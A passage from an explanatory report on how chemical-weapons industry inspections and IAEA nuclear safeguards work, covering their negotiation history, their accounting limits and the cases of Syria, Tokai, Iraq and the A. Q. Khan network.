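If the firm covers a control panel, it must give the inspectors another way to get their question answered. The British guide warns firms to use these measures sparingly because hiding things routinely will arouse suspicion.

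Inspectors have fewer rights at phosgene and methanol plants, which are outside Schedule 2. At the ink maker, a Schedule 2 plant, the treaty requires the state to give them access to records as appropriate. At a phosgene or methanol plant, they see records only if they and the state agree that this would help the inspection. They also need the state's agreement on how much access they get to other parts of the site.

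Since the treaty took effect, its member states have weakened some protections for inspectors. They decided to let inspected sites copy inspectors' notebooks so that firms could check them for trade secrets. Thränert and Tucker point out that this conflicts with the immunity the treaty gives inspection records and could make inspectors reluctant to write down their suspicions.

### The chance of a visit

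The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and the end of August 2025. It met its target of 200 inspections in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. That is a small number for such a large industry. In July 2007 member states had declared 5,776 industrial sites, of which 4,767 were other chemical production facilities. At 200 inspections a year, visiting all 5,776 sites once would take almost 29 years. The total has probably changed a lot since 2007. In Britain, for example, the number of organisations declaring other chemical production facilities fell from 125 in 2007 to 66 in 2025.

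The treaty also limits how many inspections each country must accept per year at Schedule 3 plants and other facilities combined. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the limit is three plus 5 percent of the sites the country has declared in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower.

A country with 100 declared sites can receive up to 8 inspections a year, which is 3 plus 5 percent of its sites. For a country with 400 sites, the formula gives 23, so the limit of 20 applies. If inspectors use the full allowance and never visit a site twice in the same year, a site's average chance of a visit is 8 percent in the first country and 5 percent in the second. In a country with 1,000 sites, it would be 2 percent.

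If every site has an equal chance of selection each year, a plant in the country with 100 sites has a 43 percent chance of going ten years without an inspection, and a plant in the country with 400 sites has a 60 percent chance. Actual selection is somewhat less even because the software gives some sites more weight, and some declared plants make too little to qualify for inspection.

The limit matters most in countries with large chemical industries. Figures from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) appear to show 18 to 20 inspections in these two classes in seven of the eight years from 2012 to 2019, so India was close to the maximum. Britain, with 66 declared sites, could have received up to six such inspections in 2025 but had three, so the OPCW's budget and priorities seem to matter more there than the limit.

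Schedule 2 plants are outside this national limit, and inspectors visit them more often, every three to four years on average according to the British guide. By mid-2007 inspectors had visited about half of the world's declared Schedule 2 sites at least once, but only about 8 percent of the other chemical production facilities. The gap arose partly because the treaty delayed inspections of those facilities until its fourth year.

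### Which plants should inspectors choose?

Many of these visits went to plants that posed almost no risk. Thränert and Tucker reported that inspectors had travelled to sites that turned out to make harmless chemicals such as urea or methanol. Thränert and Tucker were worried about flexible plants, which make chemicals in batches and can switch products quickly when demand changes. They thought these made up 10 to 15 percent of the declared facilities in this class, or roughly 500 plants, and that inspectors visited only a small fraction of them each year.

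The OPCW had trouble finding the risky plants because states have to declare so little about them under the treaty. A state gives each site's name, owner, location, main activities and a broad range for its output, but it does not have to name the chemicals or describe the equipment. At that time, the OPCW's staff also could not use company websites to choose sites. The objection was that such information is mainly available for rich countries, whose plants would then receive too many inspections.

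Another solution in the treaty was to let governments propose sites for inspection. The member states were supposed to agree on how to do this in the treaty's third year but failed. They also disagreed about how to distribute inspections among countries. The original selection method treated countries alike, so one with a handful of plants might host as many inspections as one with hundreds. A revised formula, due to take effect in 2008, sent more inspectors to the countries with the most plants but still left the inspectors with too little information about individual sites.

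The industry supported inspections of these plants. In its 2008 paper, the ICCA asked for well-informed inspectors and a risk-based selection method. It also noted that inspections had until then concentrated on the largest chemical-producing countries, and welcomed their spread to more countries. As with the associations' proposal in 1991, distributing inspections more fairly would also have placed more of the burden on their competitors.

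But the ICCA wanted to keep routine inspections limited and opposed making them more intensive to detect cheating. It regarded them as a way to build confidence, "rather than for detecting violations", and argued that governments should use challenge inspections if they suspected cheating.

This position is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which requires inspectors at Schedule 3 plants and other facilities to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. If they find sarin, they have detected a violation. The ICCA had a point about fairness, since a firm that nobody suspects shouldn't have to undergo a criminal investigation every few years. But its proposed division of labour works only if governments request challenge inspections.

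### The dispute over samples

A mass balance shows whether the firm's numbers agree with one another, but a chemical test can detect chemicals at the plant that the firm didn't record. The treaty requires inspectors to take samples at Schedule 2 plants to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, and allows them to do so at Schedule 3 plants and other facilities.

Governments nevertheless resisted sampling in the early years, citing cost, logistics and trade secrets. The OPCW began an 18-month trial in July 2006, but by the end of June 2007 only six inspections had included sampling, in countries including China, Switzerland and Britain. The OPCW then planned about ten a year at Schedule 2 plants. Sampling remains occasional, but it has spread to other facilities. In Britain, one inspection of such a facility included sampling in 2024, and another did in 2025.

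The ICCA accepted sampling in principle but had many reservations. It wanted clear rules on where inspectors could take samples, how to dispose of the waste and what would count as a pass or a fail. These are sensible questions when samples come from a working reactor. However, the ICCA also said that solving them was "presently not of highest priority", which suggests that its members were in no hurry.

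To protect trade secrets, inspectors usually run their gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer in a "blinded" mode. The machine separates the sample into its components and measures the fragments of each one. The software then compares the results with the OPCW's database and displays only the names of scheduled chemicals that match, so the inspectors do not see the raw data.

Inspecting plants against the treaty's schedules works well for checking whether a plant contains sarin, but it does not help against a new poison that nobody has added to the schedules. Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents called novichoks in the 1970s and 1980s, but the member states did not add any of them to Schedule 1 until 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. The addition was the first change they had made to the schedules. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone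 intends to use as a weapon, but routine inspections mostly follow the schedules.

### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection can take place at any site in the suspected country, declared or not. The country gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspection can last up to 84 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority.

According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, more than 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The organisation still holds practice inspections.

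In 2005 the United States publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violating the treaty, but did not ask for a challenge inspection in any of them. Thränert and Tucker give several reasons why a government might hold back. It might have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence. Inspectors might find nothing, either because the suspicion was wrong or because someone had moved the evidence, and the accused country would then claim to have been cleared. The accused country might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's territory.

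The US law that lets the president refuse inspections adds to the problem, because other governments can demand the same privilege. The longer governments go without requesting an inspection, the more hostile the next request looks.

The treaty lets governments ask one another for explanations in private instead. Some concerns may have ended that way without becoming public, so the lack of requests for challenge inspections doesn't prove that nobody followed up a suspicion. The possibility of an inspection may also deter some cheating, but it can hardly deter a government that has seen the procedure go unused for decades. Thränert and Tucker suggested first using challenge inspections in less dramatic cases, such as a dispute over whether a state should have declared a particular plant.

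### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared a chemical arsenal, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed.

But the declaration was false. The OPCW could never verify that it was complete, and it documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined, identifying the Syrian armed forces as the attackers in some of them. It has since concluded that the former government repeatedly tried to mislead it about the size of a secret weapons programme.

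Routine industry inspections were poorly suited to finding that programme. They can reveal that a declared plant has made more of a chemical than it reported, or is making something it did not report. But inspectors choose plants from a list that the government supplies, and a government with a secret weapons site will leave that site off. Longer visits or more precise mass balances would not have solved this.

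Some of the attacks used chlorine, which is on none of the schedules because industry uses it widely, including to purify water. The treaty bans using it as a weapon, but a plant that makes only chlorine does not have to declare it, so even a perfect record of scheduled chemicals would not have included it.

Investigators uncovered the violations by examining samples, munition remains and witness accounts from the attacks themselves. Other governments then had to decide how to respond. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a UN Security Council resolution to impose sanctions on Syria. Later that year Russia also blocked the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had been identifying the attackers. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, outside the treaty. The OPCW's member states took until April 2021 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold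 office, the first time they had done this to any member. The suspension did not make the Syrian government reveal its remaining weapons.

Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. In October the OPCW (2025) warned that its teams would probably find abandoned sites in very hazardous conditions, and its Executive Council authorised faster on-site destruction where necessary. By March 2026 the teams had visited more than 20 locations and collected 19 samples and over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

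## Nuclear safeguards: operators measure, states report, inspectors check

Chemical inspectors visit about 200 factories a year and check each one's figures for a few chemicals. In most countries, the IAEA tries to account for all the plutonium and enriched uranium that the government has declared, year after year. It can attempt this larger task because nuclear material is scarce and radioactive, and because only a few kinds of plant handle it. As in the chemical industry, though, plant employees take the original measurements.

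### From state monopoly to private plants

A 1946 US law did not allow any private, commercial use of atomic energy, according to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That began to change in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that governments share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a plan known as "Atoms for Peace". By 1954 the United States had enough uranium for its weapons and could promote other uses, according to a history in the online archive of the human-rights group ICAAD. Congress then passed a new act that let private corporations own and operate nuclear power plants (summarised in EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*).

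The US government still had a monopoly on owning nuclear fuel until 26 August 1964, when President Johnson signed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act. The act covered plutonium and enriched uranium, so an American electricity company could now own its fuel as well as its reactor.

The 1954 act also made one body, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The NRC's *History* calls protecting the public without holding back the industry's growth a difficult goal. The IAEA similarly combines promotion and oversight.

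In Britain and France the state kept most of the nuclear industry, but in West Germany and Japan private electricity and engineering companies did much of the building. By the late 1960s these companies hoped to compete with American suppliers, and their governments were about to sign a treaty that would let foreign inspectors into their plants.

### From one reactor to a whole country

Under early safeguards, a country that bought a reactor or fuel from abroad usually had to accept IAEA checks on what it had bought. Willrich records that revised rules for these checks took effect in September 1965. They are known as INFCIRC/66, after the number of the IAEA information circular that contained them. By 1968 the agency had extended them to plants that make fuel and to reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate the plutonium.

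Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative to the IAEA, explained in *Safeguards* (1971) that INFCIRC/66 covered only individual installations or given quantities of material. The state promised not to use these for any military purpose, and the IAEA also tracked the plutonium that a safeguarded reactor produced. But if the state built a second reactor with its own engineers and uranium, inspectors had no right under INFCIRC/66 to enter it.

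The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed that gap for most countries by extending safeguards to all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency therefore needed a new model agreement, which it published in 1971 as INFCIRC/153. Under it, inspectors would follow material through a country's entire fuel cycle, from conversion and enrichment to reactors and reprocessing.

INFCIRC/66 had already given firms some protection. The text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and to make its inspections compatible with prudent management of a plant. The agency can ask a state to stop building or operating a plant only if the IAEA's Board of Governors explicitly decides that it should. The industrial countries therefore did not have to win these principles in 1970. They worried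 instead that the new treaty would subject all of their plants to inspection, but none of their American competitors' plants.

### Why Washington offered to open its own plants

The treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons. The others may not have them, and only they must accept safeguards. A West German company could therefore expect foreign inspectors in its fuel factory, while a company in Pennsylvania making the same product would have none. Several governments complained that this would put their industries at a disadvantage, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013).

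West Germany also feared spying and did not want Soviet citizens as IAEA inspectors. In March 1967 Adrian Fisher, the acting head of the US disarmament agency, told the secretary of state that the Germans saw the draft safeguards article as a possible basis for communist espionage. An American official who had just held technical talks with the Germans thought a written assurance would help, because the IAEA's existing rules already let a state reject an inspector.

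Fisher also sent a draft memorandum for President Johnson, which suggested that the United States offer to put its own peaceful plants under safeguards. This would "help overcome some allied fears" about industrial espionage and interference (Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*). The offer was a way to get allies to accept the treaty. Nobody suspected the United States of secretly making bombs from civilian plutonium, since it made them openly from military plutonium.

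Johnson announced in December 1967 that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The offer covered private and government plants, including more than 80 reactors, according to a newspaper report of the time in the New Zealand archive Papers Past.

All five nuclear-armed members eventually signed voluntary agreements with the IAEA, but it has inspected very little under them. As Arms Control Wonk explains, inspections cost money, and checking one more reactor in a country that already has bombs does little to prevent their spread. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering about 875 locations in these five countries, India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, when the agency's whole programme required 8,200. For years the agency's policy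 was to add such inspections only where they had a specific benefit or a member state would pay.

So American firms carried far less of the burden than Johnson had implied. The offer still helped diplomatically, and it gave West Germany and Japan a principle to cite when they negotiated the details.

### What West Germany and Japan wanted

The IAEA's board set up a committee in April 1970 to write the new model agreement. The committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, usually with 40 to 50 governments attending. West Germany and Japan had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and states in their position made ratification depend on a satisfactory outcome. This gave them a strong bargaining position, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would have been much weaker without two of the countries most able to build them.

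Their firms had access to the talks. Ryukichi Imai, who worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company, attended many of the meetings and described them in an article printed alongside Ungerer's. He said he was trying to reflect the feelings of friends in Japanese industry and government. Vermeer's view that private parties had little opportunity to take part in nuclear governance is broadly right, but a company employee could sit in the meetings, even though only governments could agree to the text.

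Imai proposed that inspectors treat a plant as a set of closed blocks and measure what passed between them, without disturbing the processes inside. They would then use statistics to judge whether the figures were consistent. He did not want safeguards to resemble "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder", and he thought occasional visits by people might not be the most reliable source of information.

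Engineers at West Germany's Karlsruhe research centre had developed a similar approach, and the treaty's preamble already mentioned it. Inspectors would concentrate on "strategic points", where they can most easily measure, contain or watch the material. In a reprocessing plant, these include the tank where the dissolved fuel first collects and the store for the finished plutonium. A competitor who saw both places would learn little about the chemical process between them.

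The agreements that followed made this approach binding. Under East Germany's agreement, printed in English in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), inspectors "shall have access only to the strategic points" and to the plant's records during routine inspections. The agreement also requires the agency to use instruments at those points as far as technology permits.

Ungerer wrote that the state and the IAEA would define the points jointly, but the American negotiator, Myron Kratzer, wrote that the agency would select them. In practice, the points appear in a detailed attachment for each plant, which both sides have to accept. The agency therefore has to persuade the government, which will probably have consulted the operator.

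The industrial countries also secured a limit on routine inspections. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, INFCIRC/153 allows up to 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is roughly the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could receive about 2,680 person-days, enough for seven inspectors every day of the year. The limit for an ordinary power reactor is 50 person-days.

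This ceiling still allowed close inspection where the danger was greatest. Kratzer noted that it permits continuous access at large reprocessing plants, and that inspectors can make some visits unannounced. They can also request a special inspection if routine ones do not provide enough information.

The negotiators also gave national accounting systems a larger role. According to Ungerer, the IAEA would "merely" have to verify these systems' findings, which would save money. Kratzer put more weight on the agency's right to verify the data independently, because it could not rely on the inspected party's own information to conclude that nobody had diverted material. INFCIRC/153 includes both principles, and how they work in practice depends largely on how the agency balances them at a given plant.

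Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists commercial secrecy and national competitiveness among the pressures on negotiators in nuclear arms control generally. In 1970–71 those pressures produced some technically sensible rules, which gave the industrial states the efficient checks on declared material they had asked for. Limiting routine inspectors to agreed points helps them account for declared plutonium, because an hour at the right tank is more useful than a day walking the corridors. But it leaves them little chance of noticing an undeclared workshop across the road.

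Imai, of Japan's delegation, complained that the committee had run short of time and that delegates had sometimes agreed on wording they understood differently. West Germany completed ratification only in the mid-1970s, and Japan in 1976.

### Who measures and who reports

At a power reactor, accounting is fairly easy because fuel arrives and leaves in numbered assemblies, each several metres long. Inspectors can count the assemblies and check their serial numbers, so a missing one is easy to notice. They can also seal the reactor's lid between refuellings.

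Plants that handle powder or liquid are much harder to safeguard. Plutonium in solution has no serial number, and some of it sticks to pipes, filters and the inside of tanks. These plants need full material accountancy, which has three stages.

The operator divides the plant into areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. Staff weigh containers of powder. For liquids, they measure the volume in the tank and send a sample to a laboratory to determine how much plutonium it contains. About once a year, they stop or clear the process and measure everything that remains.

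The operator sends these figures to the national authority, which checks them and reports to the IAEA. The authority must report changes in stock within 30 days after the end of the month in which they happened. When one plant ships plutonium to another, both report the transfer, so plutonium that was sent but not received will show up as a difference between their reports.

IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's own records and test a selection of the material. They weigh some containers, use radiation detectors on others and send samples to the agency's laboratories. They also check the building against the drawings the state supplied, since an extra pipe could carry plutonium past a measuring point. Between visits they rely partly on equipment, which can include cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components, according to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat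 Initiative (NTI).

The result of the accounting is a figure called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg in used fuel, ships out 7,900 kg and ends with 560 kg. Its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560, or 40 kg. A chemical inspector does the same sum for an ink maker, but 40 kg of plutonium could be enough for several bombs.

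MUF may also have innocent causes. Instruments are imperfect, clerks make mistakes, and some plutonium goes out with the waste or stays in the equipment. MUF can even be negative, which means that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show. An experienced inspector would be suspicious of a plant that reported exactly zero every year.

The agency judges which losses matter by the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which someone could possibly make a bomb. It also sets a target for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of that amount. For example, the target for highly enriched uranium is one month. The IAEA (2026) counts uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction.

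| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These amounts allow for some waste in manufacturing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less, so a loss of less than 8 kg could still be enough for a bomb.

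### When the error is larger than a bomb

Measurement error grows with the amount of material a plant handles, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as the expected error for a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant. At a plant handling 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, that error is 80 kg, or ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA calls a significant quantity.

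In the example above, the plant's MUF of 40 kg was only half the expected error, so inspectors could not reasonably accuse anyone of diversion, but they couldn't rule it out either.

The loss that inspectors could detect with confidence is even larger. If the 80 kg is a standard error and errors follow a bell curve, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times as large, or 263 kg, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. That is about 33 significant quantities, so an annual balance alone would be nearly useless for detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium.

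More frequent balances make smaller diversions detectable. If the plant draws up a balance every month, it has to account for only about 667 kg at a time, and a 1 percent error is 6.7 kg. The smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect in a single month then falls to about 22 kg. Weekly balances would in theory reduce it further. But each balance also requires a measurement of the plutonium still inside the process. If this is 500 kg, a 1 percent error adds another 5 kg of uncertainty to each balance, however short the period.

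A thief who took 8 kg over a year would be harder to catch, because each month's loss would be less than 700 grams, a tenth of the monthly error. Adding up the twelve balances helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel and the annual error falls to about 23 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument may read 1 percent too high every month. Those errors don't cancel, and the annual uncertainty is back to 80 kg.

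For this reason, the IAEA doesn't rely on accounting alone. The dangerous parts of a reprocessing plant are behind thick concrete with few openings, because the radiation would otherwise kill the workers. Inspectors can put cameras and radiation detectors at those openings and put seals on the stores. These devices can detect plutonium leaving by a route it shouldn't take, even if the amount is too small to show up in the annual balance. But they can't detect plutonium leaving by a route nobody thought to monitor. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure the contents of a store again.

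Frequent balances also require the operator to share much more process data, which revives the 1970 worries about secrecy. The agency depends on the operator's help to install its instruments before the plant becomes too radioactive to enter.

### Plutonium in the glove boxes at Tokai

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai shows how a discrepancy can build up without any evidence of theft. PNC, a state-owned corporation, opened it in 1988 to make plutonium fuel for experimental reactors. Largely automatic machines handled the powder inside glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with built-in gloves for workers to reach through. Fine powder settled on the machinery and the walls, and by 1994 this residue held about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities.

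PNC and the IAEA both knew about it. The public learned of it in May 1994 from the Nuclear Control Institute, an American group that campaigned against the civilian use of plutonium. The IAEA replied that the plutonium was not missing, because the operator had declared it and it remained under safeguards inside the equipment.

That was a reasonable answer, but the agency could not weigh powder stuck inside a machine, so it had to estimate the amount with neutron detectors outside the glove boxes. If those readings were off by 12 percent, the error would be 8.4 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity. Although the critics had no proof that anyone had taken plutonium, the agency could not rule it out to its usual standard.

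Under pressure from the IAEA, PNC halted production, cleaned the plant to recover powder, and replaced old glove boxes with designs that trapped less of it. In November 1996 it reported that it had reduced the unresolved amount to less than 10 kg. The work took more than two years and cost about $100 million. Nobody found evidence of diversion, but the remainder could still have been larger than a significant quantity.

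The operator did most of the work in this case, measuring the powder, cleaning the machines and paying the bill. The inspectors checked its figures and insisted that an estimate was not good enough. Although PNC was a state corporation, it had good commercial reasons to keep the plant running and let the powder build up, so public ownership had not removed the conflict between production and accounting for the material.

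The separate reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 the Japanese government said that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, out of about 6,900 kg. The gap was 3 percent, or almost 26 significant quantities. Officials attributed it to losses in waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the used fuel had contained. The last explanation is plausible because a reactor operator calculates that amount from how the fuel was burned, and nobody can measure it precisely until the reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. But the public explanation came only after the plant had operated for about 25 years, while the detection target was one month.

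### Inspections, money and access

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites far more intensively than the OPCW inspects chemical ones. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. That averages about two per location, although inspectors spend much more time at some sites than at others. For 2024 the IAEA had reported more than 3,000 activities at over 1,300 locations, so in 2025 it carried out slightly fewer activities while covering more locations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023.

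The agency's regular budget for safeguards was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. A few rich governments, led by the United States, add voluntary contributions. Arms Control Wonk reported in 2013 that some board members had objected that these contributions threaten the agency's independence. The board consists of 35 governments, so firms have no vote on the budget or on violations. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Those governments often own or support nuclear companies, so the industry can still influence the board through them.

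The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and reached conclusions for 179 of them. For 75, it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. These were among the 138 states that had also accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. For most of the others, it could conclude this only for the material the state had declared. India and Pakistan still have agreements of the older type, which cover only particular plants and materials.

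The IAEA cannot verify even declared material if its inspectors cannot get to it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station at the end of August, but the agency was still seeking access to the damaged plants in 2026. According to the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, it could draw no conclusion for 2025 about the material Iran had previously declared at key sites, including its highly enriched uranium.

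## Secret programmes and private suppliers: what safeguards missed

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors later visited its Tuwaitha research centre, south of Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the enriched fuel for the centre's research reactors and never found any missing. In 1990 a senior IAEA official praised Iraq's cooperation as exemplary. Meanwhile, several thousand Iraqis were working on a secret weapons programme, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors never entered.

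### Iraq's second programme

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq set out to enrich uranium in secret. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in its own collector. The United States had used the method during the Second World War and later published much of how it worked. The method is slow and uses a lot of electricity, so Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. Iraq built a plant for it at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and also worked on centrifuges with help from German engineers and firms.

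Material accountancy could not have found any of this, because the secret plants used uranium that Iraq had never entered in its accounts. The accounts for Tuwaitha could therefore balance regardless of what was happening at Tarmiya. Iraq could extract some of the unrecorded uranium domestically, from phosphate ore. The early stages of production received little attention because, under INFCIRC/153, full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for fuel production or enrichment.

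The checks on declared material still had some value. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to seize the declared reactor fuel and turn it into a single bomb within months. Inspectors found the fuel untouched that November. They would probably have noticed on a later visit if it was missing, but visits were about six months apart, so Iraq might have been well on the way to a bomb by then. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

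After Iraq lost the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With the help of American intelligence, they soon found the separation equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads when they tried to photograph a convoy carrying it away.

INFCIRC/153 already required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA ask for a special inspection, so the old rules were only partly to blame. The agency had never used that power to enter a secret site. It had no spies or satellites of its own, and its member states had not encouraged it to look for secret sites. In 1992 its board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared places. The board also moved up the deadline for reporting a new plant. States could previously wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but under the new wording, known as modified Code 3.1, they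 must tell the agency as soon as they decide to build.

### What the Additional Protocol asks of firms

The board did not approve the larger reform, a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), until May 1997. A state that accepts it must describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors already at a site can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. Elsewhere they normally give 24 hours' notice.

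Inspectors can also take environmental samples, usually by wiping a cotton cloth over a surface. A laboratory then looks for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. It measures the mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights) in each one. A particle that is 60 percent uranium-235 could not have come from a plant that enriches to only 5 percent. Removing every such particle from a building is very hard.

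The protocol also covers firms that have never handled nuclear material. A company that winds carbon fibre into centrifuge rotors has no uranium, so the agency had no reason to visit it under INFCIRC/153. Under the protocol, the company's government must report the factory's location and the scale of its work every year. It must do the same for makers of nuclear-grade graphite, zirconium fuel tubes and several other products. It must also report exports of listed equipment every three months. But the government need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply information about private enrichment or reprocessing research that it neither funds nor controls.

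Governments with large civil industries, such as Germany and Japan, worried about the cost and their companies' secrets. Plant operators already had routine inspectors and did not want a second set of visits. The old complaint about unequal treatment also returned, because the nuclear-armed states could decide how much of the protocol to accept. The United States accepted all of it except where it would affect national security, and its implementing law requires a warrant if a private owner refuses entry.

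The negotiators made several concessions. The agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors can visit an equipment factory only to resolve a question about a declaration or an inconsistency, and the state normally gets a chance to explain first. The protocol also borrows managed access from the chemical treaty, so that firms can protect commercial secrets during a visit. In return, operators later got fewer routine inspections in countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material.

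Managed access did not persuade Brazil, which long declined to sign the protocol. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and said it was protecting its technology. The agency eventually agreed to inspect the pipes and valves around the machines while most of each centrifuge stayed hidden. This let inspectors check the flow of uranium but gave them little chance to learn where the design had come from.

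While preparing its first declaration under the protocol in 2004, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had used lasers four years earlier to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. A weapons programme would need far more, but the old system had missed the experiment. The board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the Security Council.

### A. Q. Khan's suppliers

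The protocol applies only to states that accept it, and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a Dutch laboratory that was a subcontractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He translated technical documents and visited the centrifuge plant at Almelo. When he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, he had copies of secret designs and knew which companies made the parts.

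That list of suppliers was perhaps as useful as the drawings. Pakistan could buy valves and hardened steel tubes from firms in Western Europe instead of learning to make them all. Export rules at the time mostly covered complete centrifuges rather than components. No law clearly required a licence for steel tubes, so one Dutch company delivered thousands of them even after its government had advised against the sale. Governments also did not always try hard to stop the programme. The United States knew about it but tolerated it during the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

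Khan's group then began to sell as well as buy. Its customers included Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges. A Malaysian engineering company made parts, a South African workshop built the piping, and Turkish firms supplied electrical equipment. Middlemen in Dubai put false destinations on the paperwork. Many of the suppliers saw only one component of the centrifuge. The Malaysian company said it had not known what its parts were for, and Malaysian police accepted this.

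American and British intelligence services had been following Khan's network for years. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to be diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let the IAEA question him directly. Courts in several countries convicted some of the middlemen, most of whom spent little time in prison.

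No routine safeguards inspection had exposed the network. It traded mainly in metal and machinery, which no nuclear accountant weighs.

### Export licences and the exporters' own principles

Governments had begun to control nuclear exports long before they caught Khan. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive that used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common guidelines in 1978. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as high-strength metals and precision machine tools. It also agreed that its members should sell reactors and fuel only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear material, although it exempted India from this rule in 2008.

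The group has grown to 48 governments, which decide by consensus and make no legally binding commitments to each other. Each government enforces the controls through its own export licensing law. A company that wants to export a listed machine must tell its government who will use it and for what, and officials can refuse a licence. A company that exports without one can face prosecution. Members tell each other about refusals so that a buyer turned away by one country cannot simply try another.

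Khan's network got around this by ordering goods just below the listed standard and by working through countries outside the group. Malaysia, for example, had no comprehensive export control law until 2010. In 2004 the group agreed that its members should be able to stop an unlisted item if they suspected it would be used for weapons. That year the Security Council also passed Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to have effective export controls but leaves the quality of enforcement to each government.

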